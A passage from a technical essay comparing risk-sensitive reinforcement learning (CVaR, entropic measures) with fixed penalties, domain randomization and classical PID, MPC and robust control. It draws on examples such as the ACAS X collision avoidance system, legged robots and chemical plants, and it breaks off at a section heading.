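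The collision avoidance system uses dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning, because engineers supply the model and the computer does not learn by trial and error. But its objective is risk-neutral. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version that assigned a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and 0.01 to an alert. Ignoring some smaller terms, an alert was worth issuing if it cut the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these penalties "somewhat arbitrarily".

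They also explain that they did not plan for the worst case because a system that does so alerts too often. The extra alerts can send aircraft into the path of a third one and make pilots less willing to comply.

The arbitrary costs were only a starting point. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite, effectively a hard constraint. FAA slides describe an automated search for better costs, which analysts periodically interrupted to revise the objective.

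The team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric, including how often it alerted and how acceptable pilots would find its advice. After the ninth round, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision to 1.48 percent of the risk with no system, compared with 3.60 percent for TCAS. It also issued at least 50 percent fewer alerts than TCAS. It did slightly worse on one measure, strengthening its initial advice 6 percent more often.

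These results came from simulation. The team replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters and generated millions more from a statistical model of US airspace. It also tested procedures such as approaches to parallel runways, and unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues added a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. They framed the search as a reinforcement learning problem, so reinforcement learning helped test the system but did not control it.

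Approval took much longer than tuning. Standards bodies finished the specification in 2018, but Maggard (2023) reported in an FAA presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, that nobody had yet applied to certify the airliner version. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European approval followed in March 2025 and the system is now in service. The FAA classifies a missing or incorrect advisory as hazardous and a false one as major, so excessive caution also counts as a failure.

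The team had to show that the resulting system was better than TCAS on metrics that pilots and regulators already used, but did not have to prove that an alert is exactly one hundredth as bad as a near collision.

### What a penalty misses

A fixed penalty per event does not account for how events cluster. Suppose one policy gives a passenger one jolt on every trip, while another gives none on nine trips and ten on the tenth. With any fixed penalty per jolt, both policies have the same average penalty per trip. But the worst tenth of trips has one jolt per trip under the first policy and ten under the second, so CVaR at α = 0.1 distinguishes them. This matters wherever harm accumulates, such as machine wear or radiation exposure.

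A designer can get around this by penalizing the total for the whole episode. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* uses for its static agent, shows what the penalty would have to be. For returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_q \left\{ q - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ q - Z)\right] \right\}$$

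At α = 0.05, this subtracts 20 points for every point by which the return falls below q. With q = 4, policy A scores 4 − 20 × 0.01 × 504 = −96.8 and policy B scores 4, so maximizing the ordinary average selects B. The right penalty can therefore reproduce CVaR. But 4 is the right threshold only because B is the best policy, so the designer would have to solve the problem before setting the penalty. In the hedging paper, the computer instead learns q during training, which is effectively risk-sensitive training.

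A penalty also covers only the failures the designer specified. For example, a collision penalty does not apply when a robot gets stuck in a doorway for an hour without hitting anything. CVaR gives extra weight to the outcomes with the lowest returns, including ones the designer did not list, provided that the reward reflects them.

Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a simulated wheeled robot to drive through a series of waypoints, with a reward of −10 for each collision. One network took α as an input and learned policies for many risk levels at once. The other, which was risk-neutral, took the size of the collision penalty as an input, up to 20. They then tested each network for 500 episodes in environments not used in training, with either a narrow field of view or sparse sensors all around the robot.

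| Setting | Collisions per episode, narrow view | Collisions per episode, sparse sensors |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Same network, α = 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Risk-neutral rival, penalty 20 | 1.58 | 0.81 |
| Risk-neutral rival, penalty 10 | 1.60 | 1.23 |

They conclude that risk-aware methods can work better than simply increasing the collision penalty. That is a fair conclusion from their tests, but a penalty of 20 is small when an episode earns more than 400 points. ACAS X's designers penalized a near collision a hundred times as heavily as an alert. Even at the risk-neutral setting, α = 1, the network that took α as an input had fewer collisions than its rival, so some of its advantage did not come from caution. With the narrow view, the most cautious setting earned less reward than α = 0.5 (404 points against 451) without avoiding more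 collisions.

In tests on a real robot in an office, with two runs of 53.7 meters each, the network had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75, while a standard risk-neutral agent had five. Two runs are too few to say much about the choice between 0.25 and 0.75.

### Proposed ways to choose α

Majumdar and Pavone tried to settle which risk measures are reasonable at all. They imagine an agency that requires each robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's risk, and they propose six axioms for setting the deposit:

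- A robot that costs more in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Changing the unit of currency changes the deposit only in proportion.
- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If their costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly the sum.
- Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

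These axioms rule out some popular measures. Suppose one controller incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely circumstances, and another incurs 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same circumstances. The second is worse in the first circumstance and equal in the rest. Yet the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first controller and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimizes that sum picks the worse controller. The entropic measure violates the axiom about currency because its β has to change whenever the unit of cost does.

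CVaR satisfies all six axioms at every α, and so do the plain average and the worst case. The axioms also allow any weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so a designer who adopts them may have to choose a whole set of weights instead of one number. They can rule out a bad formula, but they don't determine how cautious a robot should be.

Choi and colleagues made α an input, so an operator can set it on site without retraining the robot. In their example, a robot that is cautious around pedestrians may be too timid to go through a narrow passage. But this leaves the decision to someone who may know less about the system than its designer. The setting is also less precise than it looks, because their method applies CVaR to the remaining return at each step, a shortcut that Lim and Malik criticized. Setting α = 0.25 therefore does not mean that the robot optimizes the worst quarter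 of its trips.

Other methods allow the level to change over time. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) studies how well a learner keeps up with a changing α and measures the total change as

$$V_\alpha = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}|$$

A robot that switches between a risk level of 0.5 near a road and 0.1 near a school adds 0.4 to the total change in risk level with every switch. The method needs these levels as inputs, so someone still has to choose them.

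The remaining proposal is to ask people about their attitudes to risk, or to infer those attitudes from what they do. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure that explains how humans judge risk in a given task, and cite their own early work on it. This would at least give the assessor an answer based on evidence. But people's choices in ordinary driving reveal little about how they would weigh a one-in-a-million crash, and a passenger and a pedestrian may reasonably want different risk levels. Training on human preferences does not automatically determine the risk level either. The method in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* uses such preferences but still has a separate parameter for the degree of caution.

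### Is α harder to choose than a penalty?

Both the penalty and the risk level are hard to justify from first principles, but people can argue about a penalty in familiar terms. A pilot can say whether a hundred false alarms are worse than one near collision, but few people have an opinion on whether a robot should be optimized for its worst 5 percent of trips or its worst 2 percent.

More importantly, a designer who uses CVaR must choose the risk level α in addition to the penalty, because the return still has to weigh crashes against delays. The designer must also decide whether to apply CVaR once or at every step, and has to tune and defend each of these extra choices.

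In return, α makes the exact size of the penalty matter less. A risk-neutral learner chooses policy B only if the penalty for the disaster exceeds 590 points, but at α = 0.05 any penalty above 20 is enough. A designer who is unsure whether to set the penalty at 100 points or 500 gets policy B in both cases at this α. This helps less when failures are very rare, because even a twentieth of the penalty that a risk-neutral learner needs is then too large for most designers to defend.

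ACAS X is evidence against the strong form of the argument, because regulators accepted a system whose designers had chosen their initial costs somewhat arbitrarily. A team could in principle defend α = 0.05 the same way, by showing that it produces better results than the existing system on agreed tests. Or a regulator could set the level, much as banking regulators adopted CVaR for market risk. But the ACAS X team had an established system to beat and a table it could recompute in ten minutes. Most learned controllers take longer to train. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone et al., 2022) reports that earlier learned controllers for collision avoidance did worse than existing systems. A team in that position has to find a good reward function before it can ask whether a risk measure would improve on it.

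The difficulty of choosing α therefore helps explain the second gap but not the first, since neither classical controllers nor risk-neutral learners use α. It explains the second gap best where failure is a single, identifiable event such as a crash, because a penalty for that event achieves nearly everything CVaR would. Where harm builds up over an episode, this difficulty is a poor reason to avoid CVaR, because a simple penalty optimizes the wrong thing however carefully the designer chooses it.

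## The case that risk in a simulator is not risk in the world

Most learned controllers for robots train in simulators, so even a well-chosen risk level applies only to simulated episodes. The worst 5 percent of episodes in the field may be quite different from the worst 5 percent in the simulator, in which case a cautious objective has trained the robot to guard against the wrong dangers.

Risk in a simulator comes from chance (aleatoric uncertainty), the variation between episodes when the model is correct, such as whether a pedestrian steps out on a particular trip. Risk in the world also comes from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) about which model is correct, such as whether the friction of the pavement is 0.8, as in the simulator, or 0.5. Running more simulated episodes gives a better estimate of how often the robot crashes at a friction of 0.8, but not of how often it crashes at 0.5,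 however many are run.

Chance inside a simulator can be artificial. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot on CVaR at α = 0.5 and wrote the risks into the reward themselves. For example, if the simulated robot rolled by more than 1 radian, it lost 100 points with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They chose that probability so that the penalties would barely affect the average return, but CVaR at α = 0.5 can at most double such an event's weight. They still relied on domain randomization, varying the simulator during training, to prepare the policy for the real robot.

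### What CVaR buys against a wrong model

CVaR does protect against some errors in the model. The equivalence that Chow and colleagues proved can be written for returns as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] \;:\; q(\omega) \le \frac{p(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every episode } \omega \right\}$$

where p is the simulator's probability for each episode and q is the probability after an adversary has changed it. To do the most damage, the adversary raises the worst episodes to the limit. The worst fraction α, at 1/α times its old probability, then has a total probability of 1, which leaves nothing for the other episodes. The average under q is therefore the average of the worst fraction α, which is CVaR.

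If no episode is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real average return cannot be lower than the simulated CVaR at α = 0.05. This guarantee is useful to an engineer who expects moderate simulator errors but can't say where they are.

However, the guarantee covers only the average return in the field, not the tail. If disasters happen 20 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, policy A's real average is −92, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −500. To protect the worst 5 percent of real episodes against a fivefold error in the probabilities, the designer would have to train at α = 0.01, which leaves a fifth as many tail episodes to learn from.

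The limit applies to the whole path, so small errors at each step multiply over an episode. If every step along a bad path is 10 percent likelier in reality than in the simulator, a path of 32 steps is about 21 times as likely, which exceeds the limit of 20 at α = 0.05. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 32 steps in 0.64 seconds. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, had earlier proved a version in which the adversary gets a factor of 1/α at every step. This would cover these errors, but it corresponds to the nested CVaR, whose caution compounds with each step.

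The guarantee doesn't cover large errors. Suppose a joint overheats in one in a million simulated episodes but one in ten real ones. The real rate is 100,000 times the simulated one, so α would have to be 0.00001 to allow for it. If the simulator doesn't model heat at all, no α is small enough. The start-up delay in InnoCube's reaction wheels was a hazard of this kind.

The entropic risk measure has no fixed limit. It lets the adversary choose any q but charges for the distance from p:

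$$\rho_\beta(Z) = \min_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the adversary's distribution is from the simulator's. At β = 0.01, the adversary's best choice raises policy A's probability of disaster from 1 percent to 62 percent. With a large enough loss, the entropic measure can therefore allow for a 100,000-fold error in the simulated probability, but it too assigns zero probability to any event that is impossible in the simulator.

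### Working on the simulator instead

When engineers don't know exactly how the real machine behaves, they usually change the simulator. In system identification, they measure the machine's mass, friction and delays and set the simulator to match. This reduces errors in those parameters but does not add effects that the simulator lacks.

For domain randomization, *Physical AI* (2026) advises resampling each parameter on the timescale at which it really varies, so a robot's mass might change between episodes and the friction under its feet within one. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, call randomization the de facto tool for moving policies from simulation to reality and attribute this to its simplicity. The usual objective, which *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses, is

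$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \pi, \xi]\,\big]$$

where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters. Both expectations are plain averages, so standard domain randomization is risk-neutral about ignorance as well as about chance.

Plain averaging over varied simulator parameters can still help a great deal. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies that balance a pole on a simulated drone. The first was trained with fixed parameters, and the second with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10 percent. In 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, the second averaged 643 points and the first 440, although the second had scored slightly lower in training.

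The designer has to choose the ranges, which is awkward in much the same way as choosing α. Narrow ranges may not include the real machine. Wide ones produce policies that are robust but inefficient, according to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). Theory gives little guidance. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under randomization all assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas a motor's torque varies continuously.

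Robust training, which prepares a policy for the worst simulator in a set, is less common. According to As and colleagues, it usually requires significant changes to a team's training pipeline.

Another option is to train an ensemble of networks and treat their disagreement as a sign that they lack relevant training data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a test of this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. Engineers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot and measured how much an ensemble of critics disagreed about the data. The disagreement was too high to allow deployment of a new policy, even though that policy walked stably in simulation. After further adaptation, the policy passed the check, and the robot completed 60-second trials on three surfaces without a failure.

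### Caution about which simulator is right

A designer can also apply a risk measure across simulators. Suppose there are ten equally plausible simulators, and an episode returns 10 for success and −90 for failure. Policy C fails in 10 percent of episodes in every simulator. Policy D never fails in nine simulators and always fails in the tenth.

| Score | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | 0 | 0 |
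| CVaR at α = 0.1 in one of the nine simulators | −90 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 over all episodes pooled | −90 | −90 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 over the ten simulators' averages | 0 | −90 |

The real world does not switch between simulators from one episode to the next. If it resembles the tenth simulator, every robot that runs policy D will fail every time. A designer who measures risk in one typical simulator picks D, and one who pools the episodes can't tell the policies apart. C does better only on the last score, but that score doesn't account for chance, so C's failures in one episode out of ten don't lower it at all.

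Caution across simulators can also worsen performance. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated pusher that moves a T-shaped block to a target. At each step, a planner scored 128 candidate plans by their average, worst or best cost across up to 64 randomized simulators. Over 20 trials, scoring by the worst cost generally performed worst, and its performance declined as the number of simulators grew. The pusher often stalled, perhaps because a plan that reaches the block in only some simulators has a poor worst case. Scoring by the best cost performed best or nearly best.

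The paper calls the work "extremely preliminary", and it concerns a planner rather than a trained policy. The planner could also try again after a failed push, so it lost little by taking risks. Optimism is harder to justify for a robot beside a staircase, which might not be able to try again after a fall.

### From simulation to hardware

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, ran one of the more direct comparisons of risk-neutral and risk-aware training. They trained policies for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot on simulated flat ground, with randomized joint settings and sensor noise. The risk-neutral policy used PPO, while the others maximized average return subject to a minimum CVaR. All of them trained under the same randomization, so the comparison shows what the CVaR constraint adds to it.

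On the real robot, they compared success rates on flat ground, a ramp, and turf with soft cones hidden underneath:

| Policy | Flat | Ramp | Turf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR constraint, α = 0.05 | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| CVaR constraint, α = 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Risk-neutral PPO | 100% | 30% | 55% |

The training simulator contained neither ramps nor hidden cones, so these results are evidence against the claim that caution learned in a simulator is useless outside it. The results are rough, though. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each policy and surface, but success rates of 70 and 85 percent are impossible with 15 trials and possible with 20. With 20 trials, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 70 versus 30 percent about one time in 40, and as large as 85 versus 55 percent about one time in 12.

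Zeng and Dixit also tested policies at five risk levels, plus PPO, in eight altered simulators. When the robot's velocity readings drifted or its commands arrived 0.05 seconds late, the policy with α = 0.05 earned nearly twice PPO's average return. PPO did best when joint gains varied or the ground sloped by 20 degrees. They describe these two conditions as closest to training, although 20 degrees is fairly steep compared with flat ground.

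No level of caution was best everywhere, so a program tried the policies on the real robot and selected the one with the highest average reward. This made the final choice between cautious and ordinary policies risk-neutral. On flat ground, the program chose PPO within two minutes. On turf, it ruled out the policy with α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate there, because that policy moved too slowly to earn much reward.

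SPiDR deals with ignorance more directly. During training, it compares the next states that n differently randomized simulators predict, and adds their disagreement to the safety cost c:

$$\tilde c = c + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1j}, \ldots, s'_{nj})$$

Here s′ᵢⱼ is component j of the state that simulator i predicts, and λ sets how pessimistic the cost is. The policy must keep the average of this enlarged cost under a limit, so it avoids situations where the simulators disagree. In tests on a physical model race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten trials), SPiDR stayed within its safety limits. Ordinary domain randomization had met the same limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both machines.

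A third method, RAMU, applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the model. It performed comparably to SPiDR on one set of simulated benchmarks, but on the real Go1 it followed commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues ran it with default settings, so tuning might have improved it. Even so, applying a risk measure to the right kind of uncertainty did not guarantee a safe transfer. SPiDR can also miss errors, since simulators that all omit the same effect will produce similar predictions.

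Risk measures can transfer well when the simulator is accurate. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot with a CVaR-constrained policy had a safety rate of 99.1 percent in simulation and 99.2 percent in 500 real trials. Its success rate fell from 98.3 to 90.0 percent, so simulator errors affected task completion more than safety. But the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, which removed much of the uncertainty about the real environment before the trials.

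Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, describe an agent that is most cautious when its environment is unfamiliar. It starts by judging each action on the upper tail of its possible costs, then moves toward the average as it collects data and works out which environment it is in. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10, its average cost after the dynamics changed was 8.9, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR, 24.1 for a robust method and 35.9 for domain randomization. Domain randomization earned more reward, 83 compared with 50 for Han and Feng's agent.

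When Han and Feng started their agent with a risk-neutral policy instead, its cost exceeded the limit at first, then fell as data came in. This suggests that a risk measure is most useful early in a deployment, before the agent has learned much about its surroundings. The safety proof assumes the real environment lies within the range of the randomized ones, which nobody can be sure of beforehand.

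### Why both gaps could follow

An inaccurate simulator affects every policy trained in it, whatever the objective, so this argument applies mainly to the first gap. The inaccuracy also weakens the evidence an operator would use to approve a policy. The domain-randomized policies for the race car and the Go1, for example, would have passed tests run only in simulation.

The effect on the second gap is indirect. A team worried mainly about model errors has good reason to work on the simulator first, and plain PPO with domain randomization may be enough to get a robot working. This fits the observation in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) that the controllers then in use on legged robots did not explicitly model the risks of their actions.

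A risk measure can still improve a policy trained with randomization. Zeng and Dixit's cautious policies did better than PPO on the ramp with the same randomization, and training took about 15 minutes on one workstation. The sim-to-real gap is a reason for engineers to add a risk measure last, and if they have a deadline, they may never add it.

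## The case that classical control is good enough

Engineers can also avoid the simulator's errors by not training a controller. Most plants, aircraft and vehicles already use control methods older than reinforcement learning. A learned policy has to beat these methods by enough to justify replacing them.

### Three numbers to tune

The most common method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Consider a car's cruise control set to 100 km/h. The error e is the set speed minus the actual speed, and the controller sets the throttle u by

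$$u = k_p\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. Suppose the target is 100 km/h, the term adds 5 percent throttle for each km/h of shortfall, and a hill requires an extra 10 percent. With this term alone, the car settles at 98 km/h, because it takes a shortfall of 2 km/h to produce the extra throttle. The integral term adds up the shortfall over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at 100. The derivative term reduces the throttle when the speed is rising quickly, which limits overshoot.

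An engineer can tune the three constants of a PID controller on the running machine, without a model of it, and can also measure how close the loop is to instability. In cruise control, a gain margin of 2 means that the car could respond twice as strongly to the throttle before its speed began to swing more and more widely.

*On the Capability of PID Control for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2016) reports that more than 95 percent of loops in process control are PID, and that most of those omit the derivative term. It also proves that a PID controller with fixed constants can stabilize many systems whose forces are only partly known, if there is a limit on how sharply those forces change with position and speed. The result does not extend to forces that grow faster than linearly, or to systems of higher order.

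Half of the PID loops in a typical plant perform worse after six months, according to *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016). But a technician can retune a loop by changing two or three numbers, whereas a degraded neural network would need retraining and a new round of tests.

PID also works in some safety-critical products. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial pancreas from Medtronic that measures a patient's glucose and delivers insulin. It combines a PID algorithm with a model of the insulin already in the body, and updates its limits on delivery every minute. More than 200,000 patients had one by 2020.

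### Planning within limits

A single PID loop controls one quantity and has no built-in way to plan around limits. Model predictive control (MPC) does both. At each step it uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over the next N steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (x_k - r)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} u_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_k \le x_{\max},\ \ |u_k| \le u_{\max}$$

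Here x is the quantity to control, r is its target and λ is the weight on effort. As *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) explains, the controller carries out only the first action of its plan, then measures again and replans. If a reactor must stay below 200°C, an engineer can write that limit into the optimization as a hard constraint.

The 200-degree limit applies to predicted temperatures, so a disturbance can still push the real temperature over it. Engineers therefore leave a buffer below the limit. If the real temperature is normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, keeping predictions under 195 holds the chance of exceeding 200 at any one step to about 0.6 percent. The buffer limits the risk much as a chance constraint would, but operators see only a temperature instead of a probability.

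MPC usually works above PID rather than in place of it. It sets targets, and PID loops move the valves to reach them. In the ethylene plants that Samad and colleagues describe, 15 to 30 MPC controllers update every 30 to 60 seconds. A project takes 9 to 12 months and typically increases production by $1.5 million to $3 million a year. Afterwards, the plant needs a half-time control engineer or a quarterly visit from the vendor.

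### What practitioners said

Tariq Samad led two surveys of the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) and published the first in 2017. According to *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems* (2019), a blog post about the results, 23 members rated the industrial impact of each control technology. PID ranked first and MPC second, while adaptive control, robust control and hybrid systems ranked last.

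The committee repeated the exercise in March 2018, and 66 of its 77 members replied. They rated each technology's impact at the time and its likely impact over the next five or ten years (the 2020 article gives both periods).

| Technology | High impact in 2018 | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
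| Intelligent control | 24% | 59% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

These figures are opinions from a committee of control specialists, not counts of installed systems. Samad and colleagues think respondents were unaware of many applications. The 2018 survey had no separate category for reinforcement learning or risk-sensitive control, and the nearest was "intelligent control". The sector figures are even less certain. For example, robust control's 36 percent score in aerospace comes from five of the 14 respondents with experience in that sector.

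The figures are more than eight years old, and no comparable newer survey has turned up. The committee has grown to 117 members, but its January newsletter (IFAC, 2026) describes work on benchmarks, awards and startups and contains no new ratings. The surveys therefore show what practitioners valued before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

Research since then has often kept the classical controller and added learning to it. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) recommends PID tuning as a practical starting point, because the plant keeps its existing base layer and engineers can compare the results with standard tuning methods. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) proposes a learner that adjusts a PID controller. The learned chiller controller from the building trials also worked this way.

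*On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared classical controllers with a reinforcement learner in simulation. MPC with constraints performed best, followed by PID with anti-windup, which stops the integral term from building up while an actuator is at its limit. The reinforcement learner adapted to one situation in which linear controllers were expected to fail, but tuning it took several days. The comparison covered only one simulated problem, so it is weak evidence about harder ones. There is still little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 that learning has replaced classical controllers in working plants.

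### Risk sensitivity in control theory

Control theorists had an easily computed risk-sensitive method long before CVaR reached reinforcement learning. David Jacobson showed in 1973 that an engineer can minimize the entropic risk measure of the cost almost as easily as its average when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic in the error and control effort. Peter Whittle later extended this method, called linear-exponential-quadratic control, to controllers that have only noisy measurements.

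Take an error x that changes at each step by the correction u and by random noise w with a variance of 1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad C = \sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2)$$

Let y be what the next error would be without noise, and suppose that a future error costs P times its square. The entropic value of that cost is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta P (y+w)^2}\right] = \frac{P y^2}{1 - 2\beta P} + \text{constant}$$

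Now replace the random noise with an adversary who chooses w to do the most harm but pays γ²w² for it:

$$\max_w \left\{ P(y+w)^2 - \gamma^2 w^2 \right\} = \frac{P y^2}{1 - P/\gamma^2}$$

The two expressions match, apart from the constant, when γ² = 1/(2β). A controller designed to be risk-averse under random noise therefore makes the same corrections as one designed to withstand an adversary.

The adversarial version belongs to H-infinity control, a branch of robust control. It limits how strongly a system can amplify any disturbance, so that the total cost never exceeds γ² times the total squared disturbance. It needs no probabilities. Keith Glover and John Doyle proved in 1988 that the link between H-infinity and risk-sensitive control holds much more generally. Many controllers may satisfy a given H-infinity limit, and one of them, the maximum-entropy controller, is also the risk-sensitive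 optimum.

For the example, the best long-run controllers are as follows:

| β | Share of the error corrected at each step | Average cost per step | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 62% | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| Just under 0.25 | nearly 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At β = 0.1, the average cost rises by 2 percent and the worst-case amplification falls by 20 percent. Once β reaches 0.25, every controller has infinite risk. Whittle called this point neurotic breakdown.

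This kind of caution protects against some modeling errors but makes the controller more vulnerable to others. Suppose the error actually grows by 70 percent per step without correction. The risk-neutral controller leaves 108 percent of the previous error at each step, so the error keeps growing, while the cautious controller (β = 0.1) leaves 98 percent and stays stable. If instead the actuator is three times as strong as the model assumes, the risk-neutral controller overshoots to −85 percent of the previous error and remains stable, but the cautious controller overshoots to −117 percent and becomes unstable.

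An engineer can also get nearly the same controller without a risk measure. Halving the penalty on effort makes the risk-neutral controller correct 73 percent of the error at each step. The match may be less close in larger systems, but this example shows that ordinary tuning can substitute for setting a risk level.

### Caution as a robustness margin

The equivalence suggests that engineers may build in caution through a robustness margin instead of a risk measure. Industry has used robust control. Samad and colleagues report that the European Space Agency's Rosetta comet mission was the first to use H-infinity control in space, because traditional methods could not point a spacecraft with such large, flexible solar panels accurately enough. A European cargo vehicle with a robust controller docked at the International Space Station to within about 2 centimeters, compared with 8 or 9 for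 Russian craft. Seagate has used mu-synthesis, a related method, in hard disk drives since 2007.

The stated reasons in these cases were precision, flexible structures and stability, and Samad and colleagues do not mention the tail of a cost distribution. It is conjecture that the engineers would otherwise have wanted a risk measure. The equivalence covers only a particular H-infinity controller, not every robust design. Rosetta's engineers, for instance, later added a structured controller, which has a form fixed in advance and may not be the risk-sensitive optimum.

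The 26 percent figure in the survey suggests that robust control may be too rare to account for much of the caution in industry. Simpler safeguards such as PID gain margins and MPC buffers are probably more important. They are set in units that staff already use, so an engineer can defend a 5-degree buffer to a plant manager without mentioning β.

### Where the older methods struggle

PID needs an error signal, but a camera supplies hundreds of thousands of pixel values, from which another program must work out where the pedestrian is. MPC needs a model it can optimize in time. Each foot of a four-legged robot is either on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations at each time step and about 1.1 trillion sequences over a ten-step plan. Engineers can simplify the problem, for example by fixing the order of footfalls in advance, but the robot may then cope badly with a slip. When other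 drivers or robots react to the controller, the model must also predict their behavior.

The learned controllers in commercial legged robots are good evidence that classical control is not always good enough. But a robot's fall does relatively little damage, so this example does not show that refinery operators would accept learned controllers.

Fixed PID settings handle some problems poorly, even in chemical plants. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes that PID controllers often need extensive retuning, or a schedule of different settings for different conditions. Commercial aircraft use such schedules. Classical control can still be the best choice despite these weaknesses if replacing it would cause more problems than it would solve.

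### The cost of replacing a working system

A 2011 report from the IEEE Control Systems Society (IEEE CSS, 2019) describes what adopting a new control method can involve. A new way to tune PID may affect only the person who tunes the loop. An H-infinity controller requires new software, a way to obtain plant models and a tuning tool that nonexperts can use, and MPC may require new hardware as well. A reinforcement learner would probably add a simulator, a training system and people who can maintain both.

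Plants also stay with classical control out of habit and because of the equipment they already have. When programmable digital controllers arrived in 1969, plants could have changed their control strategies, but most kept PID because they replaced old devices one for one and already knew how to tune and troubleshoot PID controllers. Samad and colleagues add that a new method competes with one that engineers have refined for years. In a separate survey, cost reduction was among the top three priorities in seven of eight industry sectors.

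Suppose a learned controller would earn an ethylene plant another $300,000 a year, but might cause an accident that costs $50 million. If it adds a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and the operator should reject it. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000 and the controller could pay for itself. To rule out a 1 in 100 chance with 95 percent confidence, the operator would need about 300 accident-free plant-years. Training with a risk measure might lower the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the operator could not confirm this and would have good reason to keep model predictive control either way.

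Liability probably strengthens this preference, although there is little public evidence of how much. After an accident, a company that used its industry's standard controller can argue that it followed normal practice, while one that had replaced a working controller would have to explain why. This pressure could reverse if learned controllers built a clearly better safety record, because the standard controller would then be harder to defend.

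### A precedent for the second gap

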